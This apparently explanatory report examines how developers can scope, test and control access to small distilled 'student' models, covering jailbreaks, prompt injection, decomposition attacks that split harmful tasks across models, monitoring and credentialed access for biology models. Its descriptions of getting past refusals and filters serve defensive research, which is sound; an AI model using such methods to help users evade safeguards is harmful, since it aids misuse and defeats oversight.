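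Yunis and colleagues then attacked the scoped models. The attacker could change only the text of a request, for example by adding a fake system prompt, asking a valid question first, or having another model rewrite the request repeatedly. System prompts and supervised fine-tuning resisted these attacks poorly. Circuit breakers and probes did better, but no method was close to perfect. Circuit breakers had changed the model's internal activity throughout the prompt, while fine-tuning and preference training had changed it only near the end, which may explain why circuit breakers were harder to get around.

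### Newer results on scoping

Those results come from older models with seven to eight billion parameters. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used models of a similar size that take images as well as text. They ran each model on off-topic questions with and without a refusal such as "Sorry," appended, and averaged the difference in internal activity to get a direction associated with refusing. They then trained a small extra network to push the model's activity in that direction on off-topic questions and leave it unchanged on valid ones.

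With 200 training examples of each kind, models trained with the method refused between 79.5% and 99.5% of off-topic questions, depending on the model and the permitted subject. With prompts alone, they refused between 0% and 28.5%. On the easier of two question sets, the trained models wrongly refused at most 0.5% of valid questions, but on the harder one this reached 10.5% for mathematics. When Yang and colleagues removed the part of the training that keeps the two kinds of question apart, one model refused 80–100% of valid questions and about as many off-topic ones as before. A developer therefore needs to know how often a model refuses valid requests as well as off-topic ones. The tests used ordinary questions, so they don't show how well the method works when someone disguises a request.

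System prompts work much better on the strongest models. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used prompts to turn each model it tested into 21 different assistants, such as one for banking and one for scheduling medical appointments. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted nearly all valid questions and refused 95% of plain off-topic ones. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain off-topic questions, but two small Qwen-3 models, with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, refused only 19% and 37%. Most of the models accepted disguised off-topic questions far more often than plain ones, although a few of the strongest resisted them well.

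Students are usually small, so a developer can't assume that a student will reliably follow an instruction just because its teacher does. Probes may not help either, because Yunis and colleagues found that they worked poorly on smaller models. Lei and colleagues also tried adding a line after the user's request telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its system prompt. This helped some models a lot, raising Llama-3.3's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions from 70% to 98% with almost no downside. But it cut the share of valid questions that Gemma-3 accepted from 74% to 37%.

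The developer can also put a separate filter in front of the student, as it might for a general assistant. *Fence* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to spot off-topic queries for one application. The filter scored 0.66 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on on-topic and off-topic queries, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2. It classified 76% of the test queries correctly. A filter that approved everything would have scored 77%, because 154 of the 200 queries were acceptable, but it would have missed all 46 off-topic ones.

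Limiting a student to its task is difficult partly because nobody can say exactly where a task ends. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses models trained on a single domain, including one for a particular method of analysing how beams bend. It raises the question of where that method stops and general structural mechanics begins, and describes a formal rule for deciding what belongs to the domain as still an open problem. If the boundary is unclear even for beam analysis, it will be harder to define for "questions about laboratory protocols".

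### Restrictions that don't rely on the model's judgement

Some restrictions work even when the model misjudges which requests it should answer. The strictest is to let the model output only a fixed set of labels. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) tested RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to sort customers' requests into categories. RoBERTa scored 96.8% with the categories of the app it was trained for and exactly 0% with those of another app, because its final layer could not output them. A developer worried about misuse would want this limitation, though it is a drawback for a company that keeps changing its categories.

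In the same experiments, RoBERTa recognised only 58.1% of requests that fitted none of its categories, while Claude recognised 85.6%. The small classifier is therefore worse by the usual standards of scoping. But when it misses an off-task request, the user gets a wrong label rather than the full answer a general model might give.

Limiting answers to a set of labels is less secure if the developer does it by restricting a general model's output. If a program blocks every response except "urgent" and "routine", a user could still write, "Say urgent if Lima is the capital of Peru," and a model that follows instructions would reveal one fact. Further questions could reveal more. A classifier that has never learned to follow instructions is unlikely to follow such a request.

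A form with typed fields lets the student return more than a label but much less than free text. The invoice reader might return a date, a total and a supplier. Ordinary software can check that the date is real, the total is a number and the supplier's name appears on the invoice. It can discard any response that fails these checks, and it can block word fragments that would break the format while the student is still writing. The developer has to watch for fields that remove these limits, such as a "notes" field that accepts any text, which would let the student respond as freely as it could in a chat window.

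The developer can apply similar checks to the input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from a collection of railway documents. Before the model answers, software turns the question and the most relevant passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and rejects the question if their average similarity is below 0.3. A second check after the answer uses a threshold of 0.5. The model doesn't make either decision, so instructing it to make an exception won't work. A user could probably still get an unrelated question through by adding enough railway vocabulary to it.

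*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) presents a method, VALID, that puts a mathematical upper bound on the probability that a system produces off-topic text, even under attack. Unlike a measured refusal rate, which covers only the attacks that testers tried, such a bound also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It would not help against harmful answers that are on topic, so it suits a translation model better than a student that finds software flaws.

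Limits on tools and memory reduce what a misuser can do with an answer that gets through. A student without tools can't run code, search the web or send a file anywhere. Without memory, it treats each request as new, so an attacker can't gradually weaken its refusals over a long conversation. Lei and colleagues found some evidence that memory matters. After one disguised request had succeeded, Llama-3.3's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions in the same conversation roughly halved, though the rates for two of the four other models tested barely changed.

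The developer enforces all these restrictions, except the classifier's fixed set of labels, with software outside the student. A customer who has the model's files can remove the length limit, the format checks and the similarity thresholds in an afternoon. The customer could also replace the label layer, which is only the last part of the network, and train the rest for something else.

### What a misuser can get from one answer

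A rough way to compare interfaces is to count how many different answers each one allows. If there are $N$ possible answers, a single answer can carry at most

$$I = \log_2 N$$

bits of information, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. Ten labels allow 3.3 bits. A form with a date from the past ten years and a total below 100,000 dollars, counted in cents, allows about 12 plus 23, or 35 bits. For a 200-word summary, assume the student can choose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The limit is then $200 \times \log_2 20{,}000$, or about 2,900 bits. A program of 2,000 word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, allows about 31,000.

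| Output | Most information in one answer | What a misuser could get |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten labels | 3 bits | A choice among ten categories the developer picked |
| A date and a total | 35 bits | Two values that software can check against the invoice |
| A 200-word summary | 2,900 bits | A short explanation, a list of materials or several steps of a procedure |
| A program of about 200 lines | 31,000 bits | A working tool, or several pages of instructions |

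The last two figures are too high, because most strings of words are nonsense and most strings of code don't run. But even if the true figure for the summary were a tenth as large, one summary could carry as much information as 86 labels. An attacker who wanted that much from the label model would have to send 86 requests, each designed to extract a useful fragment, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing. Limits on the number of requests are therefore much more effective for a label model than for a summariser, where a single answer may be enough.

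Counting bits doesn't measure how valuable each bit is. A misuser could sort a thousand designs with the viral-shell predictor even if it gave only one bit per answer. A narrow output protects against misuse of knowledge that the student picked up by accident, but it does little when the misuser wants the label itself.

A summary is hard to check against the original document because it is supposed to use different words. The developer can use software to flag names and numbers that appear only in the summary. This would catch some answers drawn from the student's own knowledge, but not advice that contains no new names or numbers. Checking against the document also doesn't help when the user supplies a hazardous document and wants a clearer version of it.

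Code is even harder to restrict because comments and stored text in a program can contain any prose. A student that refuses to explain something may still write a program that prints the explanation. Software can strip the comments, but it cannot determine in general what a program will do when run. Users can also supply tools that the developer left out. For example, Pepper had no coding environment of its own, but connecting it to OpenCode gave it one.

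Limiting a student to short answers and giving it no memory helps less with code than with most tasks. A code-completion student needs to see the unfinished program to continue it, so a user can take five lines, add them to the file, and send the whole file back for the next five. Each request looks like ordinary use, and the file supplies the context that the student would otherwise have to remember. The developer can slow this down by limiting requests and can search its logs for programs that grow into something dangerous. Beyond that, the developer has to rely on the student not knowing how to write the dangerous program, or on keeping the student away from people who would ask for one.

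## Testing a student alone and together with other models

A developer can rely on a student's ignorance only after testing for it. The tests should compare the student's abilities with those its specification permits. They should also cover what a misuser could do by combining the student with other models.

### Six tests for one student

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first and save the expensive ones for students that pass. The developer should decide beforehand what counts as a failure in each test, because it's easy to explain away a bad result when a product is nearly ready.

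| Test | What a failure means | Does it matter if the developer keeps the model's files? |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | The student can't do its job, and its low scores elsewhere may only reflect poor training | Yes |
| Off-task questions | The student has abilities outside its specification, which may be harmless | Yes |
| Hazardous-knowledge questions | The student has picked up dangerous knowledge from the teacher or from an earlier model | Yes |
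| Adversarial prompting | The student has a dangerous capability that users can reach | Yes |
| Further training on hazardous material | The capability was only suppressed, or is cheap to teach | Only as a diagnosis |
| Hazardous questions with reference material supplied | The student can explain or adapt dangerous text that a user provides | Yes, if it accepts free text |

Testing starts with task performance because a badly trained student will pass most of the safety tests through general incompetence. If it can't translate a discharge letter, its failure on virology questions is weak evidence that the improved version customers eventually get will also fail them.

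The off-task questions should cover subjects close to the task as well as distant ones. A translation model that can also write limericks isn't dangerous, but this ability suggests that it still has much of a general model's knowledge, so the developer should make the remaining tests more thorough. If customers will receive the model's files, the developer should test the model without the software that checks its inputs and outputs.

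For hazardous knowledge, the developer can start with multiple-choice questions such as those in WMDP. A low score may come from refusals as well as ignorance. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) introduced a set of harmful biology questions on which some very capable models scored worse than guessing because they refused most of them. GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly. So the developer should count refusals separately from wrong answers, and ideally run the test on a copy of the student trained to answer everything.

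The difficulty of the questions matters too. Brown and colleagues found that ten models' scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their general ability in biology. For the biology part of WMDP the correlation was only 0.11, so it is a poor way to rank capable models. WMDP may still suit a student that should know nothing about the subject, since failing easy questions is better evidence of ignorance than failing hard ones. Hard questions are more useful for estimating uplift. The new set contains only questions that two weaker, freely downloadable models usually got wrong, so a student that answers them correctly offers a misuser something those models don't.

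Only about 1% of the 4,800 candidate questions passed all the filters, which left 50 in biology. That is too few to tell a student with a little knowledge from one with none. With four options per question, a student that only guesses will usually score between 13% and 37% on 50 questions, but between 22% and 28% on 1,000.

The further-training test needs a stated budget, such as 100 million tokens of public papers, 1,000 dollars of computing and twenty training settings. Without one, failing the test means little, because almost any network can learn the subject eventually. The developer should give the same training to an untaught network of the same design, as in the relearning experiments, and to a public model of similar size. If the public model does better than the student on the same budget, a misuser gains nothing by starting from the student, even if the student relearns quickly.

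Outsiders can't carry out this attack while the developer keeps the student's files private, unless the developer sells a service that lets customers train the student further. The test is still useful in-house because it helps show whether the earlier low scores came from missing or suppressed knowledge, and it indicates how much someone would gain by stealing the files.

In the last test, the developer repeats the hazardous questions with relevant text in the prompt. For a fair comparison, it should also test people who read the same text unaided, or a public model with that text in its prompt. If the student's files will be public, the developer should also give the text to the further-trained student, since combining further training with supplied text defeated every defence EleutherAI tested.

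After fixing a failure, the developer should start again from the first test, because the earlier results may no longer hold. The developer should also use new questions, because otherwise the student may only have learned to pass one set.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers try 300 adversarial prompts on a student and none of them works. If each prompt has the same chance $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

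$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a student model completes about 300 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

A 1% failure rate isn't very low for a dangerous capability. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

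The trials are also rarely independent. If the 300 prompts combine 30 harmful questions with 10 disguises, and success depends entirely on the disguise, the testers have made only 10 independent trials. The same formula then gives an upper bound of 26%.

An adaptive attacker violates the assumption more thoroughly. They read each answer, change the next prompt and reuse whatever works, so the chance of success differs on every attempt. The 1% bound applies to prompts drawn the same way as the testers' prompts, and the attacker will deliberately choose different ones. More trials of the same kind don't fix this, so the developer needs skilled testers who adapt their attacks, and should report how long they worked, what they could see and how well their best attack did.

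Results can also differ greatly between interfaces. Anthropic (2026) reports how often attackers succeed within 15 attempts when they hide instructions in material that its models read, such as web pages and emails. For Claude Haiku 5.5, its newest small model, the success rate was 7.1% overall, but 0.2% for coding tasks and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. These attacks try to make a model act against its user rather than reveal hazardous knowledge, but reporting results by interface would also suit jailbreak tests.

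Testing many students thoroughly could be expensive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used over 700,000 hours of high-end processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A small student costs less to attack than a large assistant, but a developer with fifty students still has to find testers who understand each task. The developer will probably have to concentrate testing on the students that accept free text or deal with technical subjects.

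### Distillation can weaken refusals

A developer may make a student by fine-tuning a small general model that already refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, even when the training examples are refusals.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this while trying to make models safer, in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, published in February. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, and fine-tuned three smaller models on its responses, adjusting about 0.5% of each model's parameters. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, including some languages that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o judged whether each response was safe.

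The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. All three students did worse after training on its responses:

| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After training on all the teacher's responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two persisted when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random starting points. Fine-tuning all of Gemma's parameters gave a similar result, 19.8%. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

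Part of the problem was that the teacher didn't always refuse plainly. Another model classed about a third of the teacher's responses as borderline, such as a careful discussion of a controversial subject or a tactful reply to an unsafe role-play. Students trained on these examples may have learned to engage with harmful requests without learning where the teacher would stop. Removing the borderline responses made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before fine-tuning, as the last column of the table shows, which supports this explanation. Gemma still gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as before, so there must be other causes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning also makes models forget some of their earlier safety training. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, even when trained only on simple refusals.

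These students learned to refuse rather than to do a narrow task, so a developer can't use the figures to estimate how much a translator or an invoice reader would lose. The general risk probably carries over, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples also weakened refusals. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that distillation can also make jailbreaks developed on a student work more often on its teacher.

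How much weakened refusals matter depends on what the student knows. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests to a student whose refusals weaken as much as Gemma's did, so that it answers 216 of them instead of 50. If only 2% of its answers are good enough to help, the number of helpful answers rises from 1 to about 4. If 60% are good enough, it rises from 30 to about 130.

A student with no hazardous knowledge can't give a helpful answer to a hazardous request, so weaker refusals make no difference. For example, a network trained from scratch only on invoices has never learned to refuse anything, and doesn't need to. But when a student retains its parent model's knowledge, refusals may be the main thing keeping that knowledge from users. The developer should then compare refusal rates before and after distillation, in every language the student accepts.

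### How laboratories classify their small models

A model's small size used to be a fairly good reason to expect little danger from it. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 after tests found only limited risks of the model helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore placed it under ASL-2, a lighter safety standard than the ASL-3 applied to the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 (*Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*).

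A year later, Anthropic classified its small model differently, treating Haiku 5.5 as meeting a threshold called CB-1. This means the model could substantially help a person with only modest technical training make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic released it with the same chemical and biological filters it used for Opus 5. On four automated tests, Haiku 5.5 scored about as high as Sonnet 5 or higher, but lower than Opus 5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 has also improved at finding software vulnerabilities.

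OpenAI is similarly cautious with GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of three models it released in July 2026. It treats all three as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives the next version of Luna the same classification. OpenAI adapts its safeguards to each model. For example, it gave Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, classifiers that monitor internal activity.

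These are small general models, so their classifications don't show that a narrow student would be hazardous, but they do affect how a developer should build one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), the model is designed for repetitive work such as summaries, database queries and classification requests, which is the sort of work a developer might assign to students. A developer that fine-tunes such a model to read invoices should assume that the invoice reader has dangerous knowledge until tests show otherwise.

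Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities only with automated tests, without the human experts and participants it uses for stronger models, because Haiku 5.5 isn't among the most capable models. That seems reasonable for a model that Anthropic already treats as dangerous enough to need filters. It would be less reasonable for a student released without filters, because the developer would be relying on the tests to show that the student lacks these abilities.

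Small models can still refuse well if the developer trains them to. As a coding agent, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of a set of harmful cyber requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5 and 81.0% for the much more capable Opus 5.5. It also helped with 98.9% of the permitted security requests. The losses that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore a risk of a particular kind of training, and a developer can repair them.

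### Judging the whole suite

A developer that replaces one general assistant with many students also has to consider what the students can do together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe on its own. Testing models one at a time therefore isn't enough, because answers that look harmless separately may add up to real help with misuse.

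Brown and colleagues measure this help as misuse uplift. For a set of harmful tasks $T$, it is

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that an attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes by itself. On the 50 biology questions, the weak model did about as well as guessing. GPT-5, which had answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, contributed to correct answers on 50.6% when the attacker asked it only for harmless-looking parts. The best conventional jailbreak in the study reached 18.7%.

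The uplift is a poor guide to how much real harm would follow, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than making a weapon, and Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it. Splitting up questions that the strong model was willing to answer directly lowered the score, which suggests that the attacker benefited from the strong model's knowledge rather than from the extra steps.

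Very narrow students, such as an invoice reader or a model that can only choose among ten labels, add almost nothing to such a combination. The developer should worry more about a suite that includes a code completer, a student that troubleshoots laboratory protocols and one that predicts toxicity. Someone who used all three would have much of the technical help that a general assistant provides.

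To test a suite of students, the developer can give one group of skilled testers all the students, the best freely downloadable model and ordinary sources. A second group gets the same tools without the students. The difference between the two groups' results is the suite's uplift. A third group could get the guarded assistant instead of the students, and comparing its results with the first group's would show which release helps misusers more.

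The developer doesn't need to test every combination of students separately. Ten students can form 1,023 combinations, but a person who has all ten can do anything that a person with three of them can do. The developer does have to repeat the test whenever it adds a student. It also has to repeat the test occasionally when the students haven't changed, because a new public model may provide a capability that they lack.

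### Linking requests across accounts and models

Safety classifiers that judge each request separately will miss much of this misuse, because each request may be harmless on its own. Brown and colleagues tested Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, on individual requests taken from misuse attempts. They measured its AUROC, which here is the chance that the classifier rates a harmful request as more suspicious than a harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on requests that attackers had split up. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

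The proposed defence judges the user's history as a whole. The simplest version looks at the most recent requests, but it will miss the important ones if a misuser makes many harmless requests after them. A better version gives every request a suspicion score and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to 30 in the experiment, however old they are. Another model then reads these requests together and decides whether the user is probably attempting something harmful. If so, the system blocks that user.

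How much this helped depended on the model reading the list. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained version of Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a much larger general model. The method also adds little overhead, since it stores only a few requests per user and makes one extra model call. But a large number of harmless requests still led to many more false alarms, regardless of the classifier.

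Because misusers are so rare, most people such a system flags will probably be harmless. A developer would therefore do better to review them more closely than to block them automatically.

A little probability explains why keeping requests together helps. For requests $x_1$ to $x_n$, the odds that a user is a misuser are

$$\frac{P(\text{misuser}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(\text{misuser})}{P(\text{ordinary})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{misuser})}{P(x_i\mid\text{ordinary})}$$

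if each request is independent evidence. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is a misuser, and that someone makes ten requests, each twice as likely to come from a misuser as from an ordinary user. Together, they multiply the odds by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the probability that this person is a misuser rises to about 9%. That is high enough to justify a closer look.

Now suppose the same person sends two requests to each of five students, and each student has its own log. Each log multiplies the odds by only 4, which gives a probability of 0.04%, too low for any reasonable system to flag. Real requests from one person aren't fully independent, so the difference is probably smaller in practice, but separate logs will always lose some of the evidence.

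Misuse spread across several requests is easier to detect with a general assistant, because all of a user's requests go to the same company and usually to the same account. OpenAI already uses automated systems with GPT-5.6 to look for unsafe patterns that only become visible across several conversations. With students, the developer can easily lose track of which requests come from the same user. A hospital may give all its staff one account with the developer, so the developer can't tell whether ten odd requests came from one person or from ten. The payroll firm may run its student inside its own product and never pass on its users' names.

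The developer can restore the link by requiring every product built on its students to send an identifier for each user that stays the same across products. Each student's classifier would score requests as usual, and a central system would keep the most suspicious ones from all the students. A capable model with knowledge of several fields should review these requests, since a classifier trained on payroll code is unlikely to recognize the significance of a question about cell cultures.

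Central monitoring reduces customers' privacy, and a hospital may not be allowed to send the contents of its letters to anyone. It could send only the suspicion scores, but these would be less useful because the reviewing model has to read the requests to see how they fit together. The developer can limit this problem by not monitoring students that contribute almost nothing to a combination. For example, it has little reason to collect a hospital's letters if the hospital's translator has passed all six tests.

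Even a good central system can't track every user. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user, but this may not hold if the attacker uses several accounts. Shared payment details or network addresses can sometimes connect the accounts. The developer also can't see requests to another company's model, or to one that the attacker runs on their own computer.

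The same is true of the developer's own students once customers have the files. The developer gets no logs from these students and can't withdraw them if a later release makes them more dangerous. It should therefore assume, in every future test of the suite, that a misuser already has all the students whose files it has released.

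## Deciding who may use specialists in hazardous fields

Some useful students will be hazardous however well the developer builds and tests them. A student that accurately predicts which altered viral shells will form is valuable to a gene-therapy laboratory, but the same predictions could help someone design a dangerous virus. Restricting the student's scope can't separate the two users, since both would send the same sequence, so the developer has to decide who may use the student and on what terms.

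### Limiting the user or limiting the model

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers give people a controlled way to use a model without handing over the model itself. The controls should prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping those limits by modifying or copying the model. He compares this with laboratories that print DNA for customers and screen each order first.

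A developer can limit use through the software or through the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the text in and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Removing the text makes the model worse at medicine for everyone, including people with a harmless medical purpose. Turning people away leaves the model as capable as before, but works only if the developer judges applicants correctly.

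A developer can do either, both or neither:

| | General model | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone may use it** | Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards | An invoice reader |
| **Only vetted users may use it** | Claude Mythos 5.2 | A viral-shell predictor for gene-therapy laboratories |

A developer can reliably restrict who uses a model only while it keeps the model's files. Shevlane points out that a developer can't release just enough of a model to allow its good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT released the model without the code that makes it produce text. People who found substitute code online got the whole chatbot, while everyone else got nothing usable. Recipients can also pass the files on, and the developer can't take them back if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

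A developer can protect a model that runs on a customer's computer, for example by encrypting its parameters so that it works only with a secret key. Shevlane also lists distillation, because a smaller student hides the structure of the original model and is less suited to further training, but this mainly protects the teacher. The relearning experiments suggest that retraining a small student takes little compute, so a hazardous student should stay on the developer's servers.

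OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 were an early case of structured access. The company treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It decided the rest case by case. It also wanted outside developers to turn the general model into narrow products for the public. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable, but an open-ended one would not.

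### Checking credentials subject by subject

Approving a person for a whole model can give them more access than they need. A virologist, for example, may need advanced answers about viruses but have no use for exploit code. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes granting access to one subject at a time.

His example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. A safeguard based only on the text cannot reliably tell which of them is asking. Refusing fails the vaccine designer, but answering lets an attacker collect many such answers and combine them, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-5. Users can claim anything about themselves in a chat, but an identity check, a post at a known institution or a government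 certificate is harder to fake.

The developer would first work with experts to sort sensitive topics into categories and choose a check for each. When the model produces an answer, the system classifies it and looks up whether the user has passed the check for that category. Wybitul illustrates this with the biology of pathogens:

| Risk | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
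| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

If the user lacks the credential and the system is confident about the category, the system refuses and names the credential needed. If it is unsure about the category, it can generate an answer, but log more and review the answer before sending it.

Sorting topics would take much expert work, since existing rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds. Producing a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining, cultivating and purifying it, and using special equipment, and each step has its own mix of harmless and harmful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lists ingredients as well as finished weapons, which suggests that experts can make such divisions at least in chemistry. Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that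 harmless work also needs.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a similar division of 542 test prompts written by biologists. One tier covers biology that everyone should be able to ask about, and another covers risky topics that should be open to verified researchers. A third covers a narrow group of the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. A developer using Wybitul's categories would also need something like that third tier, because a biosafety certificate shows that people can handle dangerous material properly but doesn't establish that they have good intentions.

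Identity checks, which cost under two dollars per user, prove even less. They mostly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators.

### Three ways to enforce the categories

Wybitul considers three ways to build this. One is to put a classifier on the model's output, which developers already know how to do. But to keep answers fast, they sometimes use a classifier that is less capable than the model, and attackers can exploit that gap. Another is to confine each sensitive subject to its own expert module inside one model, which nobody had tested when he wrote.

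The remaining option is to train separate models with different knowledge and send each user to the one that matches their credentials. Wybitul considers this strongly resistant to attack because the model lacks the restricted knowledge. He rejects it as impractical because a developer might have to train and maintain dozens of versions.

How many versions depends on what each model has to do. If the developer wants one all-purpose model for every possible set of permissions, and grants $n$ categories independently, it needs

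$$2^n$$

models. Five categories already require 32. But if each category has its own narrow student, the developer needs only five students, and a user with two permissions gets two of them. This makes separate models much more practical for bounded tasks. It doesn't help a researcher whose question draws on several restricted subjects at once, because no single student would know enough to answer it.

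### What the 0.85% estimate covers

Wybitul argues that requiring credentials need not inconvenience many people. To show this, he estimated how many queries would be affected by a deliberately crude system that demands verification for every question about pathogens.

He used the Anthropic Economic Index, which groups a million anonymised Claude conversations by topic and gives each topic's share of the total. He selected topics whose descriptions contained fragments such as "virus", "microb", "infect" or "genom" and left out those with words such as "nutri" that signalled a false match. If $K$ is the set of selected topics and $p_t$ is the share of conversations on topic $t$, the estimate is

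$$\sum_{t \in K} p_t = 0.85\%$$

or about 8,500 conversations in the million. A similar search for biology of any kind found 2.98%. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, it was therefore restricting a much wider range of questions than Wybitul's clumsy system would.

The estimate is probably too high for pathogens, because his search terms included "neuro" and words beginning with "cell", which match a lot of harmless biology. But the data come only from the Free and Pro versions of Claude's consumer app, so they leave out the companies and laboratories that access Claude in other ways.

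The average also hides how unevenly verification affects users. Suppose biologists send 1% of all queries and account for every question about pathogens. Then 85% of their queries would require verification, and no one else's would. Biologists who can get the certificate would face one short delay and then work normally, but those who can't would be unable to use the tool for most of their queries. A developer should therefore count the legitimate users who would fail the check as well as the queries that would trigger it.

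Wybitul makes a stronger case for using credentials only where the assistant would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users then lose nothing, because they can verify themselves or accept the refusal they would have got anyway. He adds that this need not reduce safety if the checks are strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. Some risk remains, because anyone who passes gets answers that previously required a jailbreak.

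### How GPT-Rosalind works

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a family of models for research in biology and drug discovery, and only vetted organisations can use it. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first version on 16 April, and OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is less specialised than its name suggests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), the company made it by training its general model, GPT-5.5, further on life-science data. The two models have comparable abilities outside biology. On a test of linking changes in a laboratory protocol to the experiment's results, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%.

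The change in refusals matters more for misuse. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies on vetting as the main safeguard. It also trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but those refusals depend on detecting bad intentions, which a careful misuser will hide.

OpenAI requires an organisation seeking access to show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a believable use for the model, proper oversight of its research and the ability to control who uses the model. It also verifies that non-government applicants are real businesses and screens them for compliance problems. Approved customers must limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders, so they do much of the vetting of individuals themselves.

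OpenAI looks for misuse of this model after it has answered, using classifiers, account information and sometimes specialist reviewers, and can then restrict or end a customer's access. It doesn't use the automated monitors that block unsafe answers while its flagship models are writing them. This suits researchers, because false alarms won't interrupt their work, but someone misusing an approved account may already have the answer by the time OpenAI notices.

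By November OpenAI had divided access into two tiers, which its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains to customers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and interpreting protocols, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier covers frontier biology and requires a further review. Only some approved Research organisations can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. The tiers resemble Wybitul's graduated checks, except that OpenAI approves an organisation for a tier rather than a person for a subject.

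In May, OpenAI also set up a programme for defenders, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. It offers sponsored access to developers working on outbreak modelling, early detection, screening and similar tools. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, for example, planned to test the model in systems that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. At the same time, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners and to CEPI, a coalition that works to speed up vaccine development. Defenders are a sensible group to approve first, but their work requires much of the knowledge that an attacker would want. Someone who builds a screening system has to know what a dangerous sequence looks like and how a customer might disguise it.

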